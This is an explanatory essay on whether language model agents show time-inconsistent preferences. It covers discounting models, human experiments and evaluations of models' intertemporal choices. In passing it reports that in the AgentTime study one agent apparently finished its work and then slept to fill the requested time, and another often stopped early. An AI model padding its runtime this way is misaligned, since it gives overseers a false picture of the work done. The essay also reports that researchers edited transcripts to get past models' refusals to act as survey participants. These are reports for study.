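# Do language model agents show time-inconsistent preferences over long tasks?

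## What time-inconsistent preferences are and how they can be tested

A decision-maker has time-inconsistent preferences if it makes a plan for the future and then, having learned nothing new, prefers to depart from the plan when the time comes. The idea comes from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who makes the best spending plan they can and is free to reconsider it later. He concluded that the person generally would not stick to the plan, even if all their expectations about future wants and means came true. Economists and psychologists have since used the idea to explain why people put off unpleasant work and why some pay to restrict their own later choices.

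The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, and for agents built on them. A language model agent is a language model running in a loop, where it reads the state of a task, takes an action such as running code or sending a message, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours. Early in a task, the agent makes plans that it has to carry out later. Suppose it decides at the start to leave an hour for testing its code, but then hands the code in untested when that hour comes. The agent may have given finishing extra weight once it was near, which would be time inconsistency. But it may also have discovered that the tests were unnecessary, or lost track of the plan, and these cases look much the same from the outside.

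### One choice, three discount functions

Economists call a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as $100 now or $110 in a week, an intertemporal choice. Someone who takes the $100 values $110 in a week at less than $100 today. A discount function describes how much less an outcome is worth now because it comes later. In the three discount functions that matter here, A is the amount, D is the delay and V is the value at the moment of choice.

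- Exponential discounting: V = A × δ^D. Every added unit of delay shrinks the value by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic discounting: V = A/(1 + kD). The value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. The discount rate k is per day unless stated otherwise, and a higher k means less patience.
- The beta-delta model: V = A if the outcome is immediate, and V = A × β × δ^D if it is not. Every future outcome takes a one-off cut of β, and on top of that the ordinary discount δ for each period of delay.

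Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the beta-delta model as a tractable approximation of the hyperbolic curve. The model weights successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, so when β is below 1, the largest drop is between now and the next period. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias".

Let beta be 0.8 and delta be 1, with a week as the period. The $100 now is worth 100, and the $110 in a week is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88, so this person takes the $100. If both options are moved a week later, the $100 is worth 80 and the $110 is still worth 88, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But if they can choose again after a week, the values are once more 100 and 88, and they take the $100. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one approaches is called a preference reversal.

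The table compares this person with an exponential discounter with a delta of 0.8 per week and a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.02. Each cell gives the value of the $100, then the value of the $110 that arrives a week later.

| Discounter | $100 now | $100 in one week | $100 in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-delta (β = 0.8, δ = 1) | 100 against 88 | 80 against 88 | 80 against 88 |
| Exponential (δ = 0.8 per week) | 100 against 88 | 80 against 70.4 | 41.0 against 36.0 |
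| Hyperbolic (k = 0.02 per day) | 100 against 96.5 | 87.7 against 85.9 | 64.1 against 64.7 |

The exponential discounter is very impatient but never reverses its preference. Adding n weeks to both options multiplies both values by the same positive factor, δ^n, so the larger value stays larger. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) explains this using the ratio of the discount factors at the two dates, which depends only on the gap between the dates. An agent that always takes the smaller, earlier reward, however far off both rewards are, may therefore be consistent, so impatience alone is not evidence of time inconsistency.

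The hyperbolic discounter's preference does reverse, but a one-week shift is too short to produce the reversal. At a k of 0.02, the switch comes when both options have moved back by 20 days. For this pair of sums, anyone with a k above about 0.014 takes the $100 now and switches to the $110 at some added delay short of 70 days. Researchers call a delay added equally to both options a front-end delay, and its length partly determines which reversals they can detect.

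Present-biased agents also differ in whether they foresee their own later reversals. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call agents who do sophisticated and those who don't naive. Only a sophisticated agent has a reason to want a commitment device, a step taken now that limits or penalises its later choices.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In the worked example the person could answer both questions on the same afternoon, preferring $100 now to $110 in a week, and $110 in two weeks to $100 in one. Nobody has yet changed their mind about anything. The reversal is a prediction about what will happen in a week, and the prediction needs an extra assumption. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, made that assumption explicit and tested it, by putting three kinds of question to the same students:

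- The immediate question, asked today: $100 today, or more in a week?
- The planning question, asked today: $100 in four weeks, or more in five?
- The follow-up question, asked four weeks later: $100 at once, or more in a week?

Each question was a list of twelve choices, with the later payment running from $99 to $110, so that Halevy could see at what amount a student switched to waiting. Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to both options doesn't change the choice, so a student with stationary preferences answers the immediate and planning questions alike. They are time invariant if the same question gets the same answer when asked later, so the immediate and follow-up answers match. They are time consistent if a person sticks to a choice between dated outcomes as time passes. The planning and follow-up questions concern the same dollars on the same dates, so a time-consistent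 student gives both the same answer.

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the immediate answer equals both the planning answer and the follow-up answer, then the planning and follow-up answers must equal each other.

A one-session questionnaire compares the immediate question with the planning question but has no follow-up question, so it tests only stationarity. To draw conclusions about time inconsistency from the answers, a researcher has to assume time invariance, which is an unreliable assumption for people. About half of Halevy's time-inconsistent students had given stationary answers in the first session, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed their inconsistency.

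The opposite error is also possible, because preferences can violate stationarity and still be consistent over time. In Strotz's example, a person gives extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, not because the date is near, so the weight doesn't change as the day approaches. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who likes wine now and then but not daily. They want a glass today because they had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow. They don't want one in ten days because they already know they will drink wine in nine. These preferences violate stationarity, but the person and their future self agree about day ten. Confusing the two properties is fairly common among specialists, and Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, trace a general claim about the inconsistency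 of group preferences to this confusion.

Agents have many reasons to prefer different options at different times without being time-inconsistent. A coding agent with a Friday deadline may prefer a thorough fix on Monday morning and a quick one on Thursday night, and it may have planned to do so from the start.

### What counts as time for an agent

The four weeks in Halevy's experiment with students were calendar time. For a language model agent, at least four different things can serve as time, and experiments differ in which of them they vary.

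Most studies state the delay in the prompt, such as "in a week", and the model answers immediately. It doesn't wait or receive any money, so its answer shows how it ranks two described outcomes. Even with people, choices between payments may not reveal how someone weighs enjoyment now against enjoyment later, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. A model spends nothing unless the experimenter builds spending into the task.

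Time can also mean steps in an episode. In a game or a simulated business, each turn may stand for a day, with rewards arriving at particular turns. An experimenter can have the agent plan at turn 1 and act at turn 20, which tests its preferences again after time has passed in the episode.

A third candidate is the amount of text in the model's context, which holds the instructions, tool results and earlier output that the model reads before each action. This text usually grows with the number of steps, so a change in behaviour at turn 20 could come from the nearness of the reward or from the length of the transcript. Separating the two requires padding a short episode with filler or trimming the transcript of a long one.

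Clock time is the hardest kind of time for a model to follow. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat model as alternating between an active state, in which it reads and writes, and a standby state, in which it computes nothing. The model cannot tell a minute's pause from a month's unless the next message contains a clue. While writing, it could in principle estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens (word fragments) it has produced. Wang and colleagues asked six open models which of two chatbot responses had taken longer to generate. Without time cues, accuracy ranged from 66.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 91.5% for QwQ-32B. When the researchers added timestamps that contradicted the lengths of the responses, accuracy fell to 26.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and rose to 99.2% for QwQ-32B.

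Much stronger agents can look at a clock, but not all of them act on it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. When the requested time on a task rose sixteenfold, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times longer. On the longest request for each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, at a median of 0.3 of the requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko explain this not by impatience but by Fable 5.1 mostly taking as long as the task needs, whatever the request. Working for the requested time is not strong evidence of patience either, because in 14 of 158 reviewed runs GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. The experiment offered no choice between dated rewards, so it cannot reveal a preference reversal, but it is a good reason not to treat stopping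 early as a sign of discounting.

Knowing the time may not be enough for agents to act at the right moment. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents call their tools at sensible moments as time passes in a conversation, and reported significant misalignment with human time perception. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the agents in that work kept failing even when given timestamps.

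### Asking the same agent again

Halevy put the follow-up question to the same person who had answered the planning question. With a model, it is less obvious what counts as the same respondent. A new session has no memory of the old one unless a developer supplies it. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, carry over, along with any instructions and tools the experimenter keeps in place. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use "agent" to mean the model inside its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. It seems that two sessions should at least share the same weights, harness and instructions to count as the same agent.

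If the weights and prompt stay the same, a fresh session will answer the immediate question in four weeks just as it does today, apart from some randomness. Time invariance, which is a doubtful assumption for people, therefore holds almost by construction. By Halevy's result, a failure of stationarity then implies time inconsistency: the planning session will choose the $110, but the later session that acts will choose the $100. So we should be able to learn more from one-session questionnaires about models than about people, at least for an agent that starts each session with an empty context.

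They provide much less evidence about an agent 400 steps into a task. By then the agent is reading a different text from the one it read at the start, so an experimenter has to check whether it would still answer the immediate question the same way.

If one fresh session makes a plan and a second doesn't follow it, the second arguably hasn't broken a plan, because it never made one. The two sessions are a bit like two employees working from the same handbook. The distinction may not matter to someone relying on the agent from week to week, because the plan fails either way.

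If the earlier answer stays in the context, the agent may repeat it just because it is there. Halevy did not show students their planning answers again, partly because of a similar worry that someone might choose consistently to avoid looking inconsistent. Halevy conceded that a student who memorised the answers and stuck to them would still count as time consistent. Removing the transcript takes more information from an agent than withholding the answers took from the students, who still remembered the experiment. A fresh session is suited to testing whether the agent's underlying preferences agree across dates, while a session with the transcript is suited to testing whether the agent keeps a plan it can see.

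### Other explanations of an apparent reversal

An agent that plans on the $110 and later takes the $100 may still have consistent preferences, even in a design with a proper follow-up question. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, stress that choices can be inconsistent over time even when the preferences behind them are consistent. Researchers testing language model agents have to rule out five other explanations: new information, random error, a changed goal, playing a human role, and failure to compute consequences.

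New information is the most common of these. Ericson and Laibson define consistency over preferences that are contingent on the state of the world. A person who planned to exercise and then twisted an ankle has not reversed a preference, because the plan was always to exercise unless injured. Waiting can also provide information. Cohen and colleagues note that a child who waits a few minutes for a second marshmallow and then gives up may have reasonably concluded that the wait would be longer than it first seemed. The same applies to any agent waiting for a reward with no stated arrival time. A test can avoid this problem by fixing the arrival time, or by asking the agent in advance what it would choose if it had already waited ten minutes with no result.

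Random error affects models' choices more than the word "preference" suggests, because models usually generate text by sampling and can answer the same question in two ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-4B, answering in the persona of a heroin user, had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14 today, gave a reason, and then put "LATER" as its final answer.

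Repeating the same choice helps distinguish present bias from noise, provided the researcher counts switches in both directions. If a model picks the later reward 80% of the time however near the options are, and is asked twice, 16% of pairs will switch from later to sooner (0.8 × 0.2) and another 16% from sooner to later. Present bias would produce more switches from later to sooner than the reverse. A researcher who looks only at the runs that began with a plan to wait will see 20% of them reverse, and may mistake this noise for present bias. Comparing the two directions can still mislead if answers get noisier as the context fills up. Choices then drift towards an even split, which looks just like growing impatience in a model that mostly planned to wait.

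Goal drift is an agent's movement away from its instructed goal as a task goes on. Unlike present bias, it doesn't depend on how soon a reward is due. One way to distinguish the two is to ask the agent, late in the task, to choose between two rewards that are both still far off. A present-biased agent should still choose the larger one, while an agent that has stopped caring about the rewards or has adopted some other aim has no particular reason to.

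A model that seems impatient may be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, including a lot about people who take money now rather than wait, and a model may give the answer that fits the character it is playing. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options under the future-oriented prompts, and the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also leaned towards the future when deciding as an AI. If a line in the prompt can change the result, a result from a single prompt partly reflects that prompt. However, an agent that imitated an impatient human throughout a real task would still abandon its plans, so whether the cause is imitation matters more for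 choosing a fix than for estimating the harm.

Finally, the agent may want the better outcome but fail to work out which one it is. For example, it may use simple interest where it should use compound interest. At simple interest of r per day, the present value of a sum A due in D days is A/(1 + rD), which is the hyperbolic formula with r in place of k. With compound interest, the formula is exponential. So a model that cares only about returns, but uses simple interest as a shortcut, will produce a hyperbolic curve without any bias towards the present. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent the calculated value of each option before it chooses and seeing whether its preference still reverses.

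## What experiments on people have found

The psychiatrist George Ainslie was the first to demonstrate preference reversal in the laboratory, using pigeons. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry birds a choice of two keys. Pecking the green key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the small meal didn't bring the next trial any sooner. All six birds preferred the small meal when D was 0.01 seconds, but switched to the large one at longer delays of up to 12 seconds.

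D is a front-end delay, so this is a test of stationarity. No pigeon made a plan and later abandoned it. At the end, however, the experimenters returned D to a hundredth of a second. Four birds went back to the small meal and two stayed with the large one, so even pigeons sometimes chose differently when given the same choice months later.

The early evidence came largely from surveys. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, Thaler (1981) asked people how much money at a later date would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. With continuous compounding, these imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, repeats Thaler's best-known illustration, in which some people might take one apple today over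 two tomorrow, but nobody would take one apple in a year over two in a year and a day. Collins also describes a 1995 experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein in which 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both came nearer.

Results were less uniform in larger samples. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites two studies of choices between dated payments, in which 47% and 45% of people were inconsistent. About 60% of the inconsistencies in the first study and 80% in the second were towards the present. In the rest, people were more patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones.

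### The Kirby questionnaire

The most widely used measure of human impatience is the Kirby questionnaire, also called the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. It has 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after 7 to 186 days. For each choice, there is a value of k at which the two options are worth the same under the hyperbolic formula. For $54 today or $80 in 30 days, that value is (80/54 − 1)/30, or about 0.016. Someone who takes the $54 has a k above 0.016, and someone who waits has a k below it.

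The 27 items form nine groups of three, and the items in a group have almost the same k. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists three choices with a k of about 0.006: $19 today or $25 in 53 days, $40 today or $55 in 62 days, and $55 today or $75 in 61 days. A perfectly consistent person takes the money today on every item below some k and waits on every item above it. If they take the $54 in the example above but choose $75 in 20 days over $41 today (a k of 0.041), their own k lies between 0.016 and 0.041. The scorer estimates it as the geometric midpoint, about 0.026.

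People's answers rarely all fit a single discount rate k. The usual procedure, described in *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*, is to find the k that agrees with the most answers for small, medium and large rewards separately, then take the geometric mean of the three. The scale runs only from 0.00016 to 0.25, so it cannot rank people who always take the immediate money. *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay* raised this ceiling by using an extended version with nine extra items and k values up to 4.0.

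In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave such choices to 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age who did not use drugs. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The average k was about 0.013 for the controls and about 0.025 for the heroin users. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after 77 days for the controls and 40 days for the heroin users. The average control would narrowly prefer $110 in a week to $100 now, while the average heroin user would take the $100.

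Researchers have since given language models the same questions, so these values are a natural baseline for comparison. But the smaller reward is available immediately in all 27 items, so the questionnaire never tests whether delaying both rewards equally changes the choice. The scoring also assumes the hyperbolic formula, so even an exponential discounter, whose preferences are consistent over time, would get a k, and a high one if they were impatient.

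### Why money is a poor test

When researchers asked people about the same payments twice, the reversals often did not appear. Read and colleagues (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, had people choose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, first several weeks before the sooner sum was due and again immediately before. In both experiments, people switched away from the sooner sum as often as they switched towards it, whereas present bias predicts more switching towards it. Augenblick and colleagues point to three other research teams that took care to make later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, and found almost no inconsistency over money on average.

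This could mean that people are consistent after all, or that money is the wrong thing to ask about, because people can save or borrow it. Suppose someone badly wants $100 to spend today and can borrow at 2% a week. If offered $100 now or $110 in a week, they can choose the $110, borrow $100 to spend today, and repay $102 next week. Waiting leaves them $8 better off however impatient they are, so we can learn about their borrowing rate from their choice, but not about when they want to consume.

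It isn't clear how many people reason this way. Someone who did would put all the money on whichever date paid better, and in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 86% of the money allocations were all-or-nothing. However, the discount rates they estimated from those choices were between 40% and 140% a year, far more than many people pay to borrow. They also mention an earlier experiment in which researchers explained the borrowing argument to participants in full and saw only a small effect. So the argument shows that choices over money need not reveal present bias, but it's weaker as an account of what participants were thinking.

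### Planning work and then doing it

Augenblick and colleagues asked people to schedule unpleasant work, which, unlike money, they can't bank or borrow. Their experiment is probably the best model for a test of time inconsistency, because it asked people to choose again later, which one-session surveys don't do.

The experiment ran for seven weeks with 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants copied out lines of blurry, meaningless Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the experiment received $100 in week seven, however they had scheduled the work, so they only had to decide when to do it.

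In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at five exchange rates, with each task done in week 2 removing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks from week 3. In week 2, with the work now due that day, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then drew one decision at random, and the participant had to carry it out. In both weeks, everyone had to complete ten tasks of each job before deciding. This gave them a fresh sense of how tedious the work was, and postponing the rest didn't save them from having to log in.

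The analysis covers the 80 people who completed everything and whose choices responded to the exchange rates. On average they planned 26.6 tasks for week 2, but when the day came they chose 24.1, about 9% fewer. Their estimated beta for effort was 0.89, meaning that a task a week away weighed about 11% less than the same task today. For money, their beta was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis used only three-week delays, and the 0.99 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. People's present bias about work had almost no correlation with their present bias about money.

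Participants varied a lot around these averages. By the researchers' cut-off, 56% were present-biased about effort, but 29% took on more work when the day arrived than they had chosen in advance.

In week 4, before a second round of planning and working, participants could choose a commitment device that raised the chance that their advance plan would count from 10%, as in the first round, to 90%. When the device was free, 47 of 80 participants (59%) chose it, but almost nobody would pay even 25 cents for it.

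The 59% commitment rate is not very impressive by itself, since about 40 people would have committed if everyone had tossed a coin. The pattern of who committed makes it more convincing. In the first round, those who later chose commitment had cut their week 2 work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. Their estimated beta was 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the others. Someone who had cut back because they had learned something new, such as that the week was busier than expected, should want to keep their flexibility. A person who expects to be tempted to cut back, and would rather not, has more reason to want to be held to the plan.

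However, demand for commitment is an imperfect sign of sophistication. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced this demand. To measure awareness more directly, they had 115 online workers choose how much to work over three days and predict their own later choices, with all pay arriving on the third day. On average, participants assigned 4.2 more tasks (14%) to future days than to the present day, and predicted a gap of 3.1 tasks. They anticipated most but not all of their bias, which places them between the naive and the sophisticated agents of economic theory. Their beta for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the specification, and their beta for money was again close to 1.

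Even in a design with a follow-up question, new information could still explain some changes in people's choices. Cerrone and colleagues describe a result by Strack and Taubinsky about experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again. If the experimenter sees only which option each person prefers, different assumptions about what people learned in between can explain the same choices. The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by measuring how much people would give up for an option, for instance in money.

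### Food, money and the pooled evidence

If borrowing and saving hide present bias over money, people should show it for food but not for money. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) tested this with 697 students at four Chinese high schools. In the first week, the students chose how to divide rewards between week 2 and week 5. In week 2 they made the same choices again, with the sooner reward due that day. The rewards were cash, a healthy snack such as almonds or raisins, and an unhealthy one such as Skittles or crisps. The sessions took place in class, and no student dropped out.

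The students showed present bias for all three rewards, and it was strongest for money. The estimated betas were 0.66 for money, 0.70 for healthy food and 0.72 for unhealthy food, so the prediction about food and money failed, at least in this group. One possible reason is that the students came from relatively poor backgrounds, and a teenager with little savings and no credit can't easily shift money between dates. Another is that most earlier studies of money recruited students at top universities, who perhaps had fewer problems with self-control.

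The size of the effect is less certain than it looks from those betas. When the sooner date arrived, the median student shifted only 4 percentage points of the money and 2 points of the food towards it. When Cheung and colleagues fitted the same choices with a different statistical method, the betas rose to between 0.85 and 0.89. I would be wary of comparing betas from different studies unless the studies used the same method.

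*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided a budget between two dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly by type of reward. The bias tended to be clear in studies of effort, but in studies of money it was often too small to distinguish from zero. The meta-analysis also found signs that researchers had modestly over-reported present bias, and the gap between money and other rewards shrank after correction for this.

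### Explanations that need no present bias

A curve that looks hyperbolic can have at least three other causes. They matter for machines as well as people because none of them depends on temptation.

The first is doubt about whether a later reward will arrive. If a reward has a known, constant chance of disappearing each day, its expected value falls exponentially with the delay. Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, considered someone who doesn't know that daily risk. With a risk of λ, the reward survives D days with probability e^(−λD). If the person's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average survival probability is exactly 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic formula.

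This person need not reverse their preference, though. If t days pass and the offer still stands, they have learned that the risk is probably low, and their k falls to k/(1 + kt). The values of both rewards then rise by the same factor, 1 + kt, so their order stays the same. Suppose someone with a k of 0.02 is choosing between $100 in four weeks and $110 in five. They value the rewards at 64.1 and 64.7 at first, and at 100 and 100.9 four weeks later, so they still wait. A hyperbolic discounter whose k stayed at 0.02 would then value the $110 at 96.5 and take the $100. Both people would give the same answers in a one-session questionnaire.

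Sozou's argument is mathematical, but experiments suggest that risk does affect these choices. Augenblick and colleagues describe one in which people favoured a certain sooner payment over a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. When the chances were 50% and 40%, which keeps the same ratio, people became more patient. People may therefore prefer immediate payment partly because it is certain. Reddinger (2025) found a similar effect in choices about work, with people far more present-biased when their choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that carry out one decision drawn at random, as most of those above do, may therefore understate present bias. However, doubt about payment is a poor explanation of the Berkeley results on effort, because the $100 was due in week seven whichever week people did the work.

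Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, proposed that people discount more in total when a period is split into parts. Suppose someone cuts a reward's value by 20% for any eight-month wait, whenever it begins. Three such waits in a row leave 51% of the value, but the same person might value the reward at 65% if asked about all 24 months at once. Their discount rate seems to fall as the delay grows, yet they treat an eight-month wait the same whether it starts today or next year, so delaying two rewards equally doesn't change which one they prefer. Read found strong evidence of this pattern in three experiments, and no evidence that people became more patient about later intervals of the same length. Thaler's survey can't separate the two explanations because its intervals all started immediately and differed only in length. Read's explanation doesn't cover the pigeons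 or the Berkeley participants, for whom the gap between the two dates never changed.

Valuing a delayed reward is also difficult. Someone unsure how much a delay should matter may give answers that vary too little with its length, which makes them look very impatient over short delays and surprisingly patient over long ones. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this by asking people to value sums that shrank by a fixed proportion several times but would be paid immediately. Time preferences can't affect these answers, yet the answers had the same hyperbolic shape as those about delayed rewards. People who made larger errors on these problems also showed more of the usual anomalies when the delays were real, as did people who were less sure of their answers.

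This is a serious challenge to hyperbolic curves drawn from a single session of money questions. It applies less well to the experiments on work, where people faced the same exchange rates and the same seven-day gap in both weeks, so the arithmetic was equally hard both times. The postponing also does not look like random error. Participants who had put off work on a particular decision in the first round did so again on the matching decision in the second about 35% of the time, compared with 22% for everyone else.

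## Choices between money now and money later, from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2025

Most tests of patience in language models resemble the Kirby questionnaire, in which the model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose as if money lost more than half its value by arriving a year later. Most models released in 2025 choose as if it lost between 4% and 7%. The models improved over that time, but researchers also changed the question, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from each.

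### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants who earn tokens. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later option came one to 36 months after that, and the amount grew at one of seven interest rates between 5% and 200% a year. An option one year later was therefore worth between 1,050 and 3,000 tokens. The models sometimes refused to answer and replied that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh edited the conversation to make it look as if the model had already agreed to take part.

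GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made no difference. When both payments came on the same date, it took the larger one 74% of the time, so it did respond to amounts. Goli and Singh call these preferences lexicographic, meaning the choice depends on the date, and the amount matters only when the dates are equal. No standard discount function fits these preferences, because under all of them a large enough payment makes up for any delay.

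GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it was even less willing to wait, choosing the later payment only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was around 200% a year, which makes a token a year away worth a third of a token now. When Goli and Singh used US dollars and English, the estimate fell to 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in the human studies they cite. But human estimates vary a lot. The money choices of the Berkeley participants described earlier implied rates of 40% to 140%, so GPT-4 was more impatient than the people in some experiments but not all.

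Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing made it more patient. It then chose the later payment 34.5% of the time, and its estimated discount rate fell to between about 120% and 150%. Risk and uncertainty came up more often in its explanations as the gap between the payments grew. This fits the idea that one reason to discount later money is that it might not arrive, although a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

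The models' choices also varied with the language of the prompt. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Some economists have argued that people are more patient if their language, like German or Mandarin, lets them talk about the future in the present tense. Both GPT models chose the later payment more often in such languages, but for GPT-3.5 the difference was only 2.8 percentage points. The ranking of languages changed considerably with the model and with whether it gave reasons before choosing, so I wouldn't read much into any one language's score.

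Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, checked whether models understood the choice before estimating their patience. They had nine models choose between some amount up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. To pass, a model had to value the $1,000 less the later it came, and to prefer some money later to no money now. Six models failed. Four of them (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2) preferred $0 now to some later payments, which is not impatience in any useful sense. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than people in a 1991 experiment. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo also passed the competence tests for the paper's other two games, on sharing money and gambling.

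### How EconEvals measures patience

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *EconEvals*. It covers 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between May 2024 and November 2025, so it doesn't include the strongest models of December 2026.

In the prompt, the model was choosing for a user. It had to pick either $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its choice. In the one-year questions, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. There were 240 different offers across the four delays, and each model answered each one 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials.

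From these answers, Fish and colleagues estimated the annual interest rate that best described each model's choices. Someone with a continuously compounded rate of r values $100 now the same as 100 × e^(rT) dollars in T years. At 5%, $100 now is worth the same as $105.13 in a year, so a perfectly consistent chooser would take the $100 over any smaller offer and wait for any larger one. A graph of how often this person waits, plotted against the later sum, would jump from 0% to 100% at $105.13.

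Real models produce a more gradual curve. For each candidate interest rate, the researchers measured the area between the model's curve and the step, divided it by the width of the range of offers, and averaged the result over the four delays. The rate with the smallest average is the model's implied interest rate, and one minus that average is its reliability score.

Suppose a model always refuses to wait a year for less than $103, always waits for more than $107, and picks at random in between. The best-fitting step is at about $105, which corresponds to a rate of 4.9%. The model's choices disagree with that step half the time over a $4 stretch of a $19 range, so its reliability score for that delay is about 0.89. A model that always picked at random would score 0.5.

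The competency score is the share of correct choices a model makes when it is given an interest rate to apply. The researchers told each model that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular rate, between 1% and 20%, and made offers just above and below the break-even sum. All 15 models given this test scored at least 0.94, and six scored 1.00 after rounding. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain much of their behaviour, though a model that can use a stated rate may not calculate anything when no rate is stated.

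### What the sixteen models chose

The table shows eight of the models, ordered by the date of the version that Fish and colleagues tested. The first column of numbers gives the single rate that best fits all four delays, and each of the next three gives the rate fitted to one delay.

| Model | All delays | One month | One year | Five years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
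| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

Newer models tended to be more reliable, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in reliability scores. Patience showed no such clear trend. Anthropic's models became more patient, as their implied rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models in the test, was about as impatient as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and much less patient than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 mini was the most patient, at 3.8%.

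GPT-5's discount rate is nearly constant, as it would be for an exponential discounter, but 14 of the 16 models had a higher rate for one month than for one year. This could indicate hyperbolic discounting or present bias. Fish and colleagues suggest that the choices may instead reflect the trouble of waiting for a payment. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and an extra $5 was hardly worth the bother.

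A small fixed cost of waiting is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a model discounts at exactly 5% a year but also requires an extra dollar for any delay. To give up $100 now, it would require $101.42 in a month, which implies an annual rate of 16.9%. For a one-year wait it would require $106.13, which implies a rate of 5.9%. Over five years the implied rate would fall to 5.2%, because the extra dollar is small compared with five years of interest.

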